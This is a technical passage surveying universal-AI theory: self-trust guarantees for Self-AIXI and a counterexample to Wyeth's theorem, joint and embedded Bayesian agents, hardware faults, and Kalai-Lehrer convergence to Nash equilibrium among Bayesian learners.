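With $\delta=0.001$, the odds in favour of the trusted hypothesis start at 999 to 1. In a deterministic world, percepts cannot lower these odds, because $\mu$ assigns probability 1 to each actual percept and no rival hypothesis can assign more. When one action is clearly best, the agent's actions cannot lower the odds either, because $\pi_S$ assigns that action probability 1.

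Ties are the exception, because an agent with a reflective oracle may choose between equally good actions at random, and a rival hypothesis might happen to guess its choice. If the agent in effect tosses a fair coin, each correct guess halves the odds in favour of $\pi_S$, and ten in a row would bring them down to about even. The second part of the theorem therefore requires a single best action.

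But a rival has only one chance in 1,024 of guessing ten coin tosses, and Ville's inequality, a standard result about martingales, generalizes this. When the trusted hypothesis is true, the expected odds against it never rise, so the probability that they ever grow a hundredfold is at most 1%. Starting from $\delta=0.001$, the agent has at most about a 1% chance of ever giving the rivals more than 9% of the weight. This version of the argument allows ties and random percepts, but its guarantee has a small chance of failing.

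The basin does not make the agent dogmatic, because if faulty hardware started to replace its actions, $\pi_S$ would predict them badly and its weight would fall. Wyeth calls adjusting prior weights by hand to build in trust "very clumsy". It also requires a designer who already knows $\mu$, because the trusted hypothesis describes the world as well as the agent.

### Where the proof fails

Wyeth later added a note to the post calling the theorem "currently broken", because the agent can underestimate the values of actions it does not take.

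The basin-of-attraction argument is sound, but it applies only to histories that the agent produces. To evaluate an action, the agent updates $\rho$ on taking it. If $\pi_S$ never takes that action, the update rules out the trusted hypothesis. The agent then forecasts what would follow using only the remaining $\delta$ of its beliefs, which the theorem's assumption does not restrict.

Wyeth locates the error in the step of Lemma 1 that replaces the agent's value at later histories with the value of its best action there. That step requires accurate action-values at histories the agent may never reach. The line before it has the same flaw because it gives the trusted hypothesis a weight of $1-\delta$ after every action, including actions that refute the hypothesis.

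Lemma 2 can fail for untaken actions too, because the remaining beliefs may be far too optimistic about them. Overestimates do less harm than underestimates because only overestimates lead to their own correction. If an agent overrates an action enough to prefer it, the agent will take it, and the trusted hypothesis will then cover that action.

Sink or swim is a counterexample to the theorem. If we raise the weight of $\pi_S$ from 1/2 to 0.999 and split the rest equally between the swimmer and the sinker, the hypothesis holds with $\delta=0.001$, because the agent knows the world. But a jump is still worth only 0.45, so the agent stays, and the global gap remains 0.4 however small $\delta$ is. The world is deterministic and only one action is best at each step, so both parts of the theorem fail.

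A similar example works for Wyeth's agent, which uses a universal mixture instead of a list of three policies. Let $U$ be a universal joint mixture built with a reflective oracle. Let $D$ be a hypothesis that copies the predictions of $U$ until the agent jumps, and then predicts that the agent sinks and earns nothing. Kusum (2026) proves in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the oracle's class contains every hypothesis that a program can compute from the forecasts of a member of the class, so $D$ is in the class.

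Now suppose $\mu^{\pi_S}$ has a weight of 99.9%, $D$ 0.09% and $U$ 0.01%. Because $D$ and $U$ make the same predictions up to a jump, the odds between them are still nine to one after it, whenever it happens. Jumping is worth at most 0.1 and staying is worth at least 0.4995, so the agent stays forever. The dogmatic prior works the same way, except that here the agent expects the punishment to come from itself.

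### Trust at every history

The exact case worked because the self-model was right everywhere. The approximate version has to keep that feature. Suppose that for every history and every action, whether or not the agent would take it,

$$\big|Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)-Q^{\pi_S}_{\xi}(h,a)\big|\le\delta.$$

Let $a$ be the action the agent takes and $b$ any other. Then

$$Q^{\pi_S}_{\xi}(h,a)\;\ge\;Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)-\delta\;\ge\;Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,b)-\delta\;\ge\;Q^{\pi_S}_{\xi}(h,b)-2\delta.$$

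The middle step holds because the agent picks the action with the highest $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}$. The one-step gap is therefore at most $2\delta$ at every history. Kim and Lee's chain, which bounds any policy's global gap by a discounted sum of one-step gaps, then gives

$$V^*_\xi(h)-V^{\pi_S}_\xi(h)\;\le\;2\delta\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)\;=\;\frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\delta=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the agent loses at most 0.02. Neither Wyeth nor Kim and Lee state this result, but it follows from standard bounds in a short derivation. It does not require exploration, a deterministic world or a unique best action.

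For Self-AIXI with the corrected action-value, the bound on the loss is half as large. Taking the highest-valued action at every step is never worse than following $\zeta$, so the self-model can underestimate the value the agent achieves but never overestimate it. This removes the first $\delta$ from the chain of inequalities and leaves a bound of $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.01. The factor of 2 is still needed if the agent only approximates its action-values.

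The halved bound cannot be improved. Suppose one button pays 0.50, another 0.51 and a third nothing, with $\gamma=0.9$. The self-model predicts that the agent will always press the 0.50 button, except that straight after a press of the 0.51 button it assigns a probability of just over 2.2% to the agent pressing the worthless one. This doubt lowers the value of the 0.51 button by just over 0.001, which is enough to make the agent choose the 0.50 button instead. The agent therefore loses 0.01 at every step and has a global gap of 0.01. This is about ten times the reduction in value for a single decision, because the doubt affects every decision.

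The result concerns optimality under $\xi$, so an agent that satisfies the condition can still avoid the water forever because it believes there are sharks in it. Replacing $Q^{\pi_S}_{\xi}$ with $Q^{\pi_S}_{\mu}$ in the condition would give the same bound in the true environment, but the agent would then also have to be right about what would happen after every action it does not take.

### Building the condition in

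A large prior weight on $\pi_S$ does not secure trust at every history, because ordinary updating removes that weight after any action that $\pi_S$ would not take. A designer could instead fix the self-model so that it never updates. Suppose that after every history, however strange, it predicts the agent's own choice with probability 0.9999 and leaves 0.0001 for everything else. With $\gamma=0.9$, the resulting error in any action-value is at most

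$$\gamma\times\frac{0.0001}{1-\gamma}=0.0009,$$

so the condition holds with $\delta=0.001$. The self-model and the policy refer to each other here, but a reflective oracle can handle that.

This agent is almost a planner, so it would never learn to expect its own malfunctions, just as AIXI doesn't in the nuclear clean-up example. Wyeth suspects that some trade-off between self-trust and this kind of learning is unavoidable.

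### Why experience cannot confirm it

Unless the designer builds the condition in, the agent's history cannot show whether it holds, because the condition covers every possible future sequence of actions and percepts and the agent experiences only one. An agent that meets the condition and one that violates it can have identical histories if they differ only in how they would act in situations neither has encountered.

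Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, works out how far accuracy on training data carries over to new behaviour. The paper covers models of the environment, not self-prediction, but the same difficulty applies to both. Even a model with the lowest possible prediction loss can be wrong about situations that do not occur in training.

Suwandi bounds the error in a new policy's estimated value by the sum of two terms: the chance of entering a situation that training covered too thinly, and a term that grows with the square root of the excess training loss. For example, suppose the excess training loss is a millionth of a bit, and the new policy reaches no situation more than a thousand times as often as the training policy did. The model's estimate of the new policy's value is then within 0.019 of the true value. If the new policy goes straight to a situation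 the training policy never reached, the first term is 1 and the bound is uninformative.

Kusum's results on partial rules have the same limit. They show that a universal mixture with a reflective oracle learns a regularity that governs only some of the symbols in a sequence, even when no program could generate the rest. "After a jump, the agent swims" is such a rule, but the mixture learns it from actual jumps, and the agent on the island never jumps.

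### Comparison with the sensible off-policy condition

| | Self-trust in Wyeth's theorem | Trust at every history | Sensible off-policy condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Doubt about the agent's own path | The error in every action-value | The gap after the worst next action, relative to the gap after the agent's own |
| Mentions optimal behaviour | No | No | Yes |
| Says something about untaken actions | No | Yes | Yes |
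| Holds in sink or swim when the agent stays | Yes | No | No |
| Global gap | No bound | At most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ | Tends to zero if the agent's policy is in its class |

Trust at every history is much easier to interpret. It depends only on whether the self-model is right, which a designer can determine without knowing the best policy. It also degrades smoothly as $\gamma$ increases. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.02 requires $\delta=0.001$ at $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.0001$ at $\gamma=0.99$, whereas the off-policy argument fails once $1+\alpha$ reaches $1/\gamma$.

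Neither condition implies the other. In the example with the 0.50 and 0.51 buttons, the trust condition holds everywhere to within about 0.001. The off-policy condition fails because the self-model's gap is 0.01 after the agent's usual press and just over 0.0111 after the better one, a ratio just above $1/\gamma$. In sink or swim, suppose the self-model gives a 60% chance of swimming. The agent jumps and swims, no choice matters afterwards, and the off-policy condition holds from then on. But the self-model undervalued the jump by 0.36, which is far too much for the trust condition to guarantee anything.

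The second case also shows that trust at every history is a strict requirement. The agent jumps as soon as the self-model's probability of swimming exceeds $5/9$, but the general bound guarantees a loss of at most 0.02 only once that probability reaches about 99.9%. The condition is clear, but it requires accuracy even where a rough estimate would lead to the right choice.

### Cooperative oracles and the search for a repair

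Wyeth's note suggests that cooperative oracles might rescue the theorem. Garrabrant (2017) introduced the idea in *Cooperative Oracles*, in joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. Many reflective oracles exist because there is often more than one consistent set of answers about programs that refer to each other. A cooperative oracle's answers lead to an outcome that no alternative could improve for one program without making it worse for another. For example, if two players each cooperate with the same probability as the other, every probability is consistent, and a cooperative oracle selects full cooperation.

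Sink or swim has this structure when the designer gives a weight of 0.999 to "whatever the agent in fact does". Staying is consistent, as the refutation of the theorem showed. Jumping is also consistent, because if $\pi_S$ jumps and swims, a jump confirms the trusted hypothesis instead of refuting it, and is worth about 0.9. An oracle that picked the better of the two would make the agent jump.

The same reasoning covers any known, deterministic world in which the best action beats every other by more than $\delta$ at each step of the best path. Under the trusted hypothesis, that action's value is then at least $1-\delta$ times its true value, and doubts about the alternatives can only lower their values. Good behaviour is therefore one of the consistent outcomes. A full repair would still have to handle near-ties and worlds the agent does not yet know, and show that a cooperative oracle's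 criterion for a good outcome selects the right solution for this agent. It would also replace the assumption about the agent's beliefs with one about the oracle.

Nobody appears to have done this. Garrabrant stopped the post series because a co-author planned a formal paper, and later referred a reader who asked about it to Diffractor, the forum user behind sink or swim. None of the twenty posts that Wyeth wrote or co-wrote between late July 2025 and mid-August 2026 has a title indicating a repair. Meulemans and colleagues, writing four months after Wyeth's post, kept the off-policy condition for agents with a fixed planning horizon, and Kim and Lee turned to exploration. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies the related question of which properties of an agent persist over time, but for agents that follow versions of updateless decision theory. In July 2026, AIXI Labs, a safety organisation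 that Wyeth helped start, still listed among its open questions how best to model embedded agents that reason about themselves.

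## Guarantees for an agent that is part of the world it predicts

Self-AIXI uses only its actions to update its beliefs about itself, and only its percepts to update its beliefs about the world. An agent with a single joint mixture $\rho$ uses both actions and percepts to update all its beliefs, so its action can change what it expects to see next. This suits an agent that is part of the world it predicts, but a mistake about itself can then make its predictions of everything else worse.

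### Learning about the world from one's own action

Meulemans and colleagues call each hypothesis in a joint mixture a universe. A universe $\lambda$ gives a probability $\lambda(a\mid h)$ to each next action and $\lambda(e\mid h,a)$ to each next percept, so it describes the agent and its environment together. When the agent acts, Bayes' rule reweights the universes before the percept arrives:

$$w(\lambda\mid h,a)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)},\qquad \rho(e\mid h,a)=\sum_\lambda w(\lambda\mid h,a)\,\lambda(e\mid h,a).$$

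Suppose a manufacturer sells robots and two-button machines in matched sets, and one set in ten is generous. In a generous set, the risky button pays 1 with probability 0.8, and the robot presses it 90% of the time. In the other sets, which are stingy, the button pays 1 with probability 0.3, and the robot presses it 10% of the time. Out of 100 sets, the robot will press the risky button first in 9 of the 10 generous sets and 9 of the 90 stingy sets, so half of the robots that press it are in generous sets. A robot that counts its own press as evidence about which kind of set it is in therefore raises its forecast of a payout from 0.35 to 0.55.

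Pressing the risky button does not affect the machine, but it is evidence about the manufacturer, which is a common cause of the robot's habits and the machine's payout rate. Evidential decision theory uses this evidence when it evaluates an action. Causal decision theory treats the action as an intervention from outside, so it updates the weights only on percepts and leaves the forecast at 0.35. If the safe button pays 0.5 and only the next reward matters, the evidential robot presses the risky button, while the causal robot presses the safe one.

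The forecast of a 0.55 payout rate is correct for robots that press as often as expected from the manufacturer's figures, and the forecast of 0.35 is correct for a robot whose arm somebody else pushes. But neither universe on the robot's list describes a robot that presses because of the calculation above. Such a robot would press in either kind of set, so its press is not evidence about the machine.

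The mistake gets worse with experience. Suppose the machine is in fact a 30% one, and the robot presses the risky button every time.

| Presses so far | Payouts so far | Forecast for the next press, counting actions as evidence | Forecast counting percepts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.550 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.660 | 0.315 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.797 | 0.312 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.800 | 0.300 |

Each press multiplies the odds of a generous set by 9, while a failure to pay divides them by only 3.5, so the robot would grow more confident that the machine is generous even if it never paid. The grain-of-truth condition fails because the list omits the true universe, in which the robot always presses and the machine pays 30% of the time. If the robot had held separate beliefs about itself and its environment, a bad self-model would not have affected its percept forecasts.

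Meulemans and colleagues nevertheless prefer evidential updating for embedded agents. They argue that such an agent deliberates inside the universe, so treating its choice as an outside intervention discards evidence. They also point out that current sequence models estimate conditional probabilities, which the evidential rule needs.

When the list contains the truth, linked beliefs can make prediction easier. The joint prior gives a generous set a weight of 0.1, which limits the total expected prediction error to 3.3 bits. With separate priors, the generous machine and the habit of pressing each have a weight of 0.1, so the pair has a weight of 0.01 and the limit is 6.6 bits. The actual errors may be closer together than these limits, but Meulemans and colleagues prove that the joint mixture's total error, averaged over universes by their prior weights, is never larger than that of separate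 mixtures. If the prior treats policy and environment as independent, the joint agent behaves exactly like one with separate mixtures.

A simplicity prior never treats an agent and its environment as independent. When the two share a long piece of code, a program for the whole universe needs to include that code only once. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the ratio between a universe's weight and the product of its two parts' weights can be arbitrarily large. This holds for every choice of programming language.

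### Joint AIXI and unlucky actions

The most direct way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its whole history, including its own actions, with the universal mixture over sequences. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyse this agent, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Its mixture $\rho$ covers every process whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The agent uses the conditional probabilities $\rho(e\mid h,a)$ as its model of the environment and plans optimally under that model.

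As with AIXI, no program of the kind on the list can carry out the agent's planning. Because joint AIXI also predicts its own actions, the true process is outside its class even when the environment is simple, so the merging theorem does not apply. A guarantee may still be possible for the percepts, since a program does generate those once it receives the actions. Because so little is known about the actions, Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose them.

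Under that assumption, the joint mixture $\rho$ can fail to converge to correct predictions even in a trivial environment. Suppose each percept is a copy of the action just taken, so that action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 0 earns nothing. Wyeth and Hutter adapt an earlier theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to show that for some action sequence, the probability that $\rho$ gives to the correct percept keeps dipping below some fixed number less than 1. If that number is 0.9, for example, the product of these probabilities is below 0.00003 after a hundred dips, and it tends to zero. The corresponding product for AIXI's ordinary mixture never falls below the prior weight of the copying environment. The joint mixture's percept forecasts therefore do not dominate AIXI's. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's do not dominate the joint mixture's either.

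The universal mixture also gives some probability to the history ending, because a program may stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter show that removing this possibility helps. They use Solomonoff normalisation, which divides the probability of each next symbol by the total for all next symbols. In any deterministic environment on the list, the normalised probability of the correct next percept tends to 1, whatever the actions are, as long as the history continues.

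Together, the two results show that the original forecast goes wrong because the mixture keeps assigning too much probability to the history ending. If the excess were on the wrong percept instead, normalisation would not correct it. For example, a forecast might give 0.6 to the correct percept, 0.001 to the wrong one and 0.399 to the history ending, and normalisation would raise the 0.6 to 0.998.

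The positive result is weaker than merging. It covers only the next percept after the action the agent takes, and only in deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter leave the stochastic case open but think the result probably does not extend to it.

Nobody knows whether joint AIXI ever chooses an unlucky sequence of actions. In the copying environment, no program can produce such a sequence. If joint AIXI settled on action 1, which always earns the full reward, the whole history would be computable and the mixture would learn to predict it. The negative theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for arbitrary actions, but does not show that joint AIXI behaves badly.

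### What a reflective oracle changes

With a reflective oracle, the agent's actions no longer have to be treated as an adversary's. Let $\rho$ now be the universal mixture over all processes that a program with access to the oracle can generate. Wyeth studies an agent that takes the action with the highest expected return under $\rho$, using $\rho$ to predict its own later actions. The query that let Self-AIXI compare two actions also works here, so some program with access to the oracle carries out this policy. If the environment is also in the oracle's class, then so is the process formed by the agent and environment together. The mixture therefore dominates this process, and the merging theorem applies to both actions and percepts.

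The oracle also removes most of the difference between joint and separate mixtures. Wyeth argues in two steps that the two are equal up to a constant factor:

- One program with the oracle can take its actions from $\zeta$ and its percepts from $\xi$. The combined process $\xi^\zeta$ is therefore on the joint mixture's list, and $\rho(h)\ge c_1\,\xi^\zeta(h)$ for every history.
- The oracle can also compute $\rho$'s conditional probabilities. Its percept forecasts $\rho(e\mid h,a)$ therefore form an environment on $\xi$'s list, and its action forecasts form a policy on $\zeta$'s list. Multiplying the two dominance inequalities gives $\xi^\zeta(h)\ge c_2c_3\,\rho(h)$.

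If $c_1$ is $2^{-20}$ and the other two constants are $2^{-15}$ each, the ratio of $\rho(h)$ to $\xi^\zeta(h)$ always lies between $2^{-20}$ and $2^{30}$. The two mixtures therefore dominate the same processes, and any merging guarantee for one also holds for the other. Only the second step needs the oracle. Without the oracle, a program may be unable to approximate the conditional probabilities of a process on the list from below, and the theorem about the copying environment shows that dominance can fail.

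This is compatible with the result that a simplicity prior links policies and environments without limit, because that result compares the weights of individual universes, while this one compares whole mixtures. A separate mixture can make up for the missing link with one extra environment that copies $\rho$'s percept forecasts. In the example of the matched sets, this would be an environment in which pressing the risky button makes payouts more likely. It gives the same forecasts as the joint mixture, but treats the press as a cause of payouts rather than a clue about them. Wyeth concludes that the choice between the mixtures is only a matter of inductive bias. Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is embedded, and the joint agent can learn that it is not.

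Two mixtures that agree up to a constant factor can still lead to different behaviour. Suppose one mixture gives a payout a probability of 0.9 after an action the agent has never taken, and the other gives it 0.1. These probabilities differ by a factor of nine, which is well within the constants above. The equivalence transfers only guarantees about prediction on the agent's own path.

### Accurate prediction without good action

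Meulemans and colleagues define an embedded Bayesian agent for any list of universes, with or without an oracle. Its ideal policy, the embedded best response, keeps $\rho$'s percept forecasts and replaces its action forecasts with a policy $\pi$ of the agent's choice:

$$\rho^\pi(h_{1:t})=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\pi(a_i\mid h_{<i})\,\rho(e_i\mid h_{<i},a_i).$$

The embedded best response is a policy that maximises the value $V_{\rho^\pi}(h)$ at every history. Like AIXI, it plans all its future actions, so unlike the $k$-step planners, it does not use its self-model.

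To plan, the agent must be able to update on every action, including those it is certain not to take. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that $\rho$ assigns positive probability to every finite history and every next action. One fully random hypothesis is enough to ensure this, as with Self-AIXI's policy mixture. A related worry is that an agent might read its own source code and become certain of its next decision. Wyeth notes that the universal mixture with an oracle never reaches exact certainty, so its forecasts stay defined. What happens as the probabilities of some actions get very close to zero is an open problem.

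Let $\mu^\pi$ be the true universe, in which the agent's actual policy $\pi$ acts in the true environment. Theorem 3.11 shows that if $\rho$ dominates $\mu^\pi$, then with probability 1 the total variation distance between their forecasts of the entire future tends to zero, both before and after the agent's next action. The self-model converges too, even for an embedded best response that never uses it. The proof applies the merging theorem directly.

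The assumption is circular in the same way as Self-AIXI's. The agent's policy depends on its prior, so changing the prior can change which universe is the true one, and the list must cover that universe too.

Theorem 3.11 does not guarantee good actions. Suppose one button always gives a reward of 0.6 and another always gives a reward of 1. The agent's list has two universes with equal weight. In the first, the agent always presses the 0.6 button and gets 0.6. In the second, everything is random, and rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1 are equally likely.

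Pressing the better button would refute the first universe and leave only the random one, with an expected reward of 0.53 forever. The familiar button has a higher expected reward, so the embedded best response presses it at every step, as the first universe predicts. The grain of truth and the grain of uncertainty both hold, and the agent's forecasts become perfect, but it loses 0.4 at every step. The grain of uncertainty ensures only that the forecast for the better button is well defined, not that it is accurate. A larger discount factor would not make the agent explore, because there is nothing to learn in the random universe.

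Linked beliefs can strengthen such traps. An agent with separate beliefs avoids an action because of what it expects the action to cause, while an embedded agent may also take the deviation as a sign that it lives in a poor universe. Meulemans and colleagues suggest adapting Thompson sampling to embedded agents but leave this to future work.

### When the hardware changes the action

The example of the robot in the radioactive rooms shows what a self-model can add. Let $f(a'\mid h,a)$ be the probability that the hardware carries out action $a'$ when the agent selects $a$, and let $f\circ\pi$ be the resulting policy when the agent selects actions using $\pi$.

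Suppose the robot can sort waste outside for a sure reward of 0.6, or enter a room where cleaning earns 1 and standing idle earns 0. Inside the room, radiation turns "clean" into "idle" half the time. Assume that only the current round's reward counts. If AIXI's history records the actions that the hardware carried out, cleaning always earns 1 in that history and idling always earns 0, so AIXI's model of the environment is exactly right. But AIXI never predicts its own actions, so it values the room at 1 and keeps going back, earning an average of 0.5 instead of the 0.6 it could earn outside.

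Another agent looks one step ahead and uses $\rho$ to predict what follows. It learns from the same record that it stands idle half the time in that room, so it values entering at 0.5 and stays outside. Self-AIXI could learn this too, since its policy mixture also predicts the actions that occur. The embedded best response could not use this knowledge, because it assumes that it will carry out its whole plan. The benefit therefore comes more from relying on the self-model for later actions than from using a joint mixture.

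Wyeth also describes "hardened AIXI", which recalculates at each step what it would have chosen in the past and replaces the recorded actions in its history with those choices. The fault then looks like part of the environment, in which selecting "clean" earns a reward of 1 only half the time. This agent also values the room at 0.5.

The guarantee for the self-predicting agent starts from the oracle's class. If programs with the oracle can compute the environment $\mu$, the policy $\pi$ and the fault $f$, then the true process $\mu^{f\circ\pi}$ is in the class, and $\rho$ merges with it. If the faults also leave every action at least a fixed chance $\delta$ of occurring at every step, this gives the convergence of action-values that Wyeth stated without proof:

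$$Q_\rho(h_{<t},a)-Q^{f\circ\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t},a)\to0\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

The argument extends from the agent's own path to other actions in the same way as for Kim and Lee's exploring Self-AIXI. With $\delta=0.001$ and a total variation distance of 0.00001 between the two forecasts, every estimated action-value is within 0.01 of its true value, so the value of the action the agent chooses is within 0.02 of the best action's value. Since the distance tends to zero, this gap eventually falls within any $\varepsilon>0$.

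"Best" here means the best next action, taking later faults as given. If the faults amount to taking a uniformly random action with a small probability $\tau$ at every step, then Self-AIXI with faulty hardware is the same agent as Kim and Lee's, and their bound on the global gap applies. Larger faults, or faults that depend on the situation, need a separate argument.

The result also concerns the action the agent selects, which may differ from the one the hardware performs. Wyeth considers two harmless kinds of fault. In some situations, the hardware ignores the selection, so all selections are equally good. In others, each unselected action has the same probability of replacing the selected one, and this probability is less than one divided by the number of actions. For example, if there are four actions and each unselected action has a 0.2 probability of replacing the selected one, the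 selected action still occurs 40% of the time, so selecting the most valuable action is still best.

Suppose that a robot's crossed wires swap left and right. If the simpler agent prefers to go left, it selects left and goes right, even if it has learned to predict this. Hardened AIXI would learn to select right, and so would go left. Wyeth defends the simpler agent by arguing that a decision theory should identify the action the agent wants, assuming that it has control. Hardened AIXI gives the more useful guarantee to a designer whose robot has crossed wires.

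### The objection from unlimited computation

All these agents need unlimited computation, but a computer inside the world has less computing power than the world that contains it. According to Wyeth, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of the work on embedded agency began, consider the need for unlimited computation one of AIXI's main failings. An agent with unlimited computing power never needs a calculator or a scratchpad, and never has to decide what is worth thinking about. Wyeth admits that a theory of unlimited embedded agents risks being a "theory of nothing", since every agent in a computationally limited universe is limited too.

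Nate Soares's "Heating Up" game illustrates the complaint. A box holds ten prizes but gives each agent only one. A very long calculation would open the box completely, but the box destroys the prizes if it detects too much heat from the agent. AIXI does not represent its own thinking as producing heat. Wyeth replies that an approximation of AIXI would learn how its calculations affect its surroundings if it controlled which ones run on its hardware.

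The more general reply is that some problems of embedded agency do not come from a shortage of computation, so more computing power will not fix a design that fails on them. AIXI would keep entering the radioactive room however fast its computer was. Studying unlimited agents isolates such problems. Wyeth acknowledges, however, that the behaviour of ever larger agents may depend on whether the agent or its environment gains computing power faster, so there may be no single limit to study.

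Wyeth and Hutter add that a limit-computable reflective oracle gives the agent an anytime algorithm, one that keeps improving its answer for as long as it runs. They still call the agent's lack of computational limits a serious weakness, and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. In the most literal form of embedding, Orseau and Mark Ring represent the agent as a set of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its environment. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this model is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

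The objection is strongest against the positive theorems. Merging requires the true universe to be among the agent's hypotheses, and an agent smaller than its world generally cannot compute the predictions of such a hypothesis. Meulemans and colleagues expect any practical approximation to violate the grain-of-truth condition, and leave open whether its predictions would get slightly worse or fail badly. They can fail badly, as in the example of the matched sets, where one missing universe made the robot almost certain of a payout rate of 80% while it was seeing 30%.

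## Guarantees when several such agents interact

When two learners share a world, each has to include itself in its model of that world, because predicting the other learner requires predicting what that learner will come to expect of it. An agent acting alone can often leave itself out of its model, as AIXI does.

For player $i$, the game and the other players' policies together form an ordinary environment $\mu_i$, so the earlier definitions of value still apply. A policy is a best response if no other policy has a higher value in $\mu_i$, and an $\varepsilon$-best response if its global gap there is at most $\varepsilon$. The players' policies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response, and an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium if each is an $\varepsilon$-best response.

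A Nash equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, here with the payoffs that Meulemans and colleagues use:

| A player's own action | Payoff if the other cooperates | Payoff if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium if the players meet only once, but there are many more if they play forever. Suppose both players follow grim trigger, a policy of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever. With $\gamma=0.9$, and with values in the same units as the payoffs, cooperating against grim trigger is worth 2, while defecting is worth $0.1\times3+0.9\times1=1.2$. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for both players to always defect, so a proof that players converge to a Nash equilibrium does not show whether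 they will earn 2 per round or 1.

### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem of 1993 concerns players who repeat one game forever. It has three conditions:

- Each player knows its own payoffs and sees every action that the others take.
- Each player holds independent beliefs about each opponent's policy and plays a best response to those beliefs.
- Each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, so that its forecast of the whole course of play dominates the true process.

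It follows that for every $\varepsilon>0$, with probability 1, there is a time after which the players' behaviour is $\varepsilon$-close to that of some $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Players do not need to know each other's payoffs or that the others are Bayesian. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* stated that they must know the latter, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* corrects this.

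The proof starts from the merging theorem, by which each player's forecast converges to the truth. Since there are finitely many players, all their forecasts are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth from some time on. Each player is then playing a best response to nearly correct beliefs about what will happen, so the players are in an $\varepsilon$-subjective Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium is subjective because players may still be wrong about what would happen after actions they never take.

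The remaining step deals with those errors. When the forecasts are exactly right, we can construct new policies that produce the same play. If player $i$ takes an action that its original policy would never take, the new policies make the others respond exactly as player $i$ expected. Deviating then gives player $i$ the payoff it expected, which is no more than it already gets. The new policies therefore form a true Nash equilibrium with the same observed behaviour. The construction works because everyone can see who deviated, and because a player who knows its own payoffs can be wrong only about how others would act. Kalai and Lehrer prove a corresponding result for forecasts that are only approximately right.

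The players never adopt these new policies, so their real policies may not be best responses to each other. Suppose each player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma assigns 99% probability to the other always defecting, and spreads the remaining 1% over policies that defect until some step $s$, cooperate at that step, and continue to cooperate unless the other defects after step $s$. None of these policies would reward a player for cooperating first. With $\gamma=0.9$, the best response is to defect until the other player cooperates and to cooperate from then on.

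Both players follow this policy, so both defect forever. Their forecasts become perfect, and their behaviour matches the equilibrium in which both always defect. But if either player cooperated once, the other would cooperate from the next round on, which would be worth $0.9\times2=1.8$ instead of 1. Each player knows the game and has a grain of truth, but it keeps defecting because it has a false belief about what would happen if it cooperated, and it never tries cooperating.

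According to *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Kalai and Lehrer concluded that each player's policy itself becomes an $\varepsilon$-best response. The example shows that this version of their conclusion is too strong.

### Bayesian players who know the game

Wyeth and colleagues apply the theorem to the oracle-computable class $\mathcal P^O$, to which Nachbar's impossibility theorem does not apply. Each player forecasts every opponent's play with the dominant policy mixture $\zeta$ and plays a best response from the same class. The grain of truth condition then holds, so Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion follows for every computable repeated game.

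In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability. The randomness comes from how the oracle breaks ties, since a Bayesian player never needs to randomise.

Wyeth and colleagues see this as a Bayesian justification of Nash equilibrium. They see no convincing reason for a Bayesian player to adopt an equilibrium policy from the start. For example, a player whose opponent has usually chosen rock in similar games should choose paper, not randomise evenly among the three moves. Equilibrium behaviour comes later, as the players learn about each other.

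Players who know each other's policies from the start do not need to learn. Both papers on the grain of truth problem prove that such players have optimal policies in any computable game, and that programs with a reflective oracle can compute them. These policies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the example where both players defect forever, knowing each other's policies would keep them from mistakenly believing that cooperation would go unrewarded.

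### When the players do not know the game

If players also have to learn their payoffs, they can be wrong about the rewards for actions they never take. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein show how poorly agents can play as a result. In their example, two Bayes-optimal agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules, or even that they have an opponent. The matcher, which wins when the coins match, repeats heads, heads, tails, while its opponent always shows heads, so the matcher wins two thirds of the rounds.

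The matcher could win every round by always showing heads, as long as its opponent kept playing the same way. The opponent could win every round by showing the reverse of the matcher's sequence. But each agent has a dogmatic prior that makes changing its policy look disastrous, so neither ever deviates, and they never approach a Nash equilibrium even though the grain of truth condition holds throughout.

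This could not happen if the agents knew the rules. The opponent would then know that it could win half the rounds on average by tossing a coin, whatever the matcher does, so no belief about the matcher could make it settle for winning a third of them.

In general games, players may also observe different things, so each has a private history that carries some information about the others' histories. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1995 that Bayesian players with a grain of truth then converge to a subjective correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player responds optimally to its own beliefs and private information, and its experience does not contradict those beliefs. Convergence to such an equilibrium guarantees very little about how well the players do. For any deterministic policy, Meulemans and colleagues construct beliefs that make it look optimal. Their construction works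 for all players at once, so in any game, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective equilibrium for some choice of beliefs.

### Exploring together

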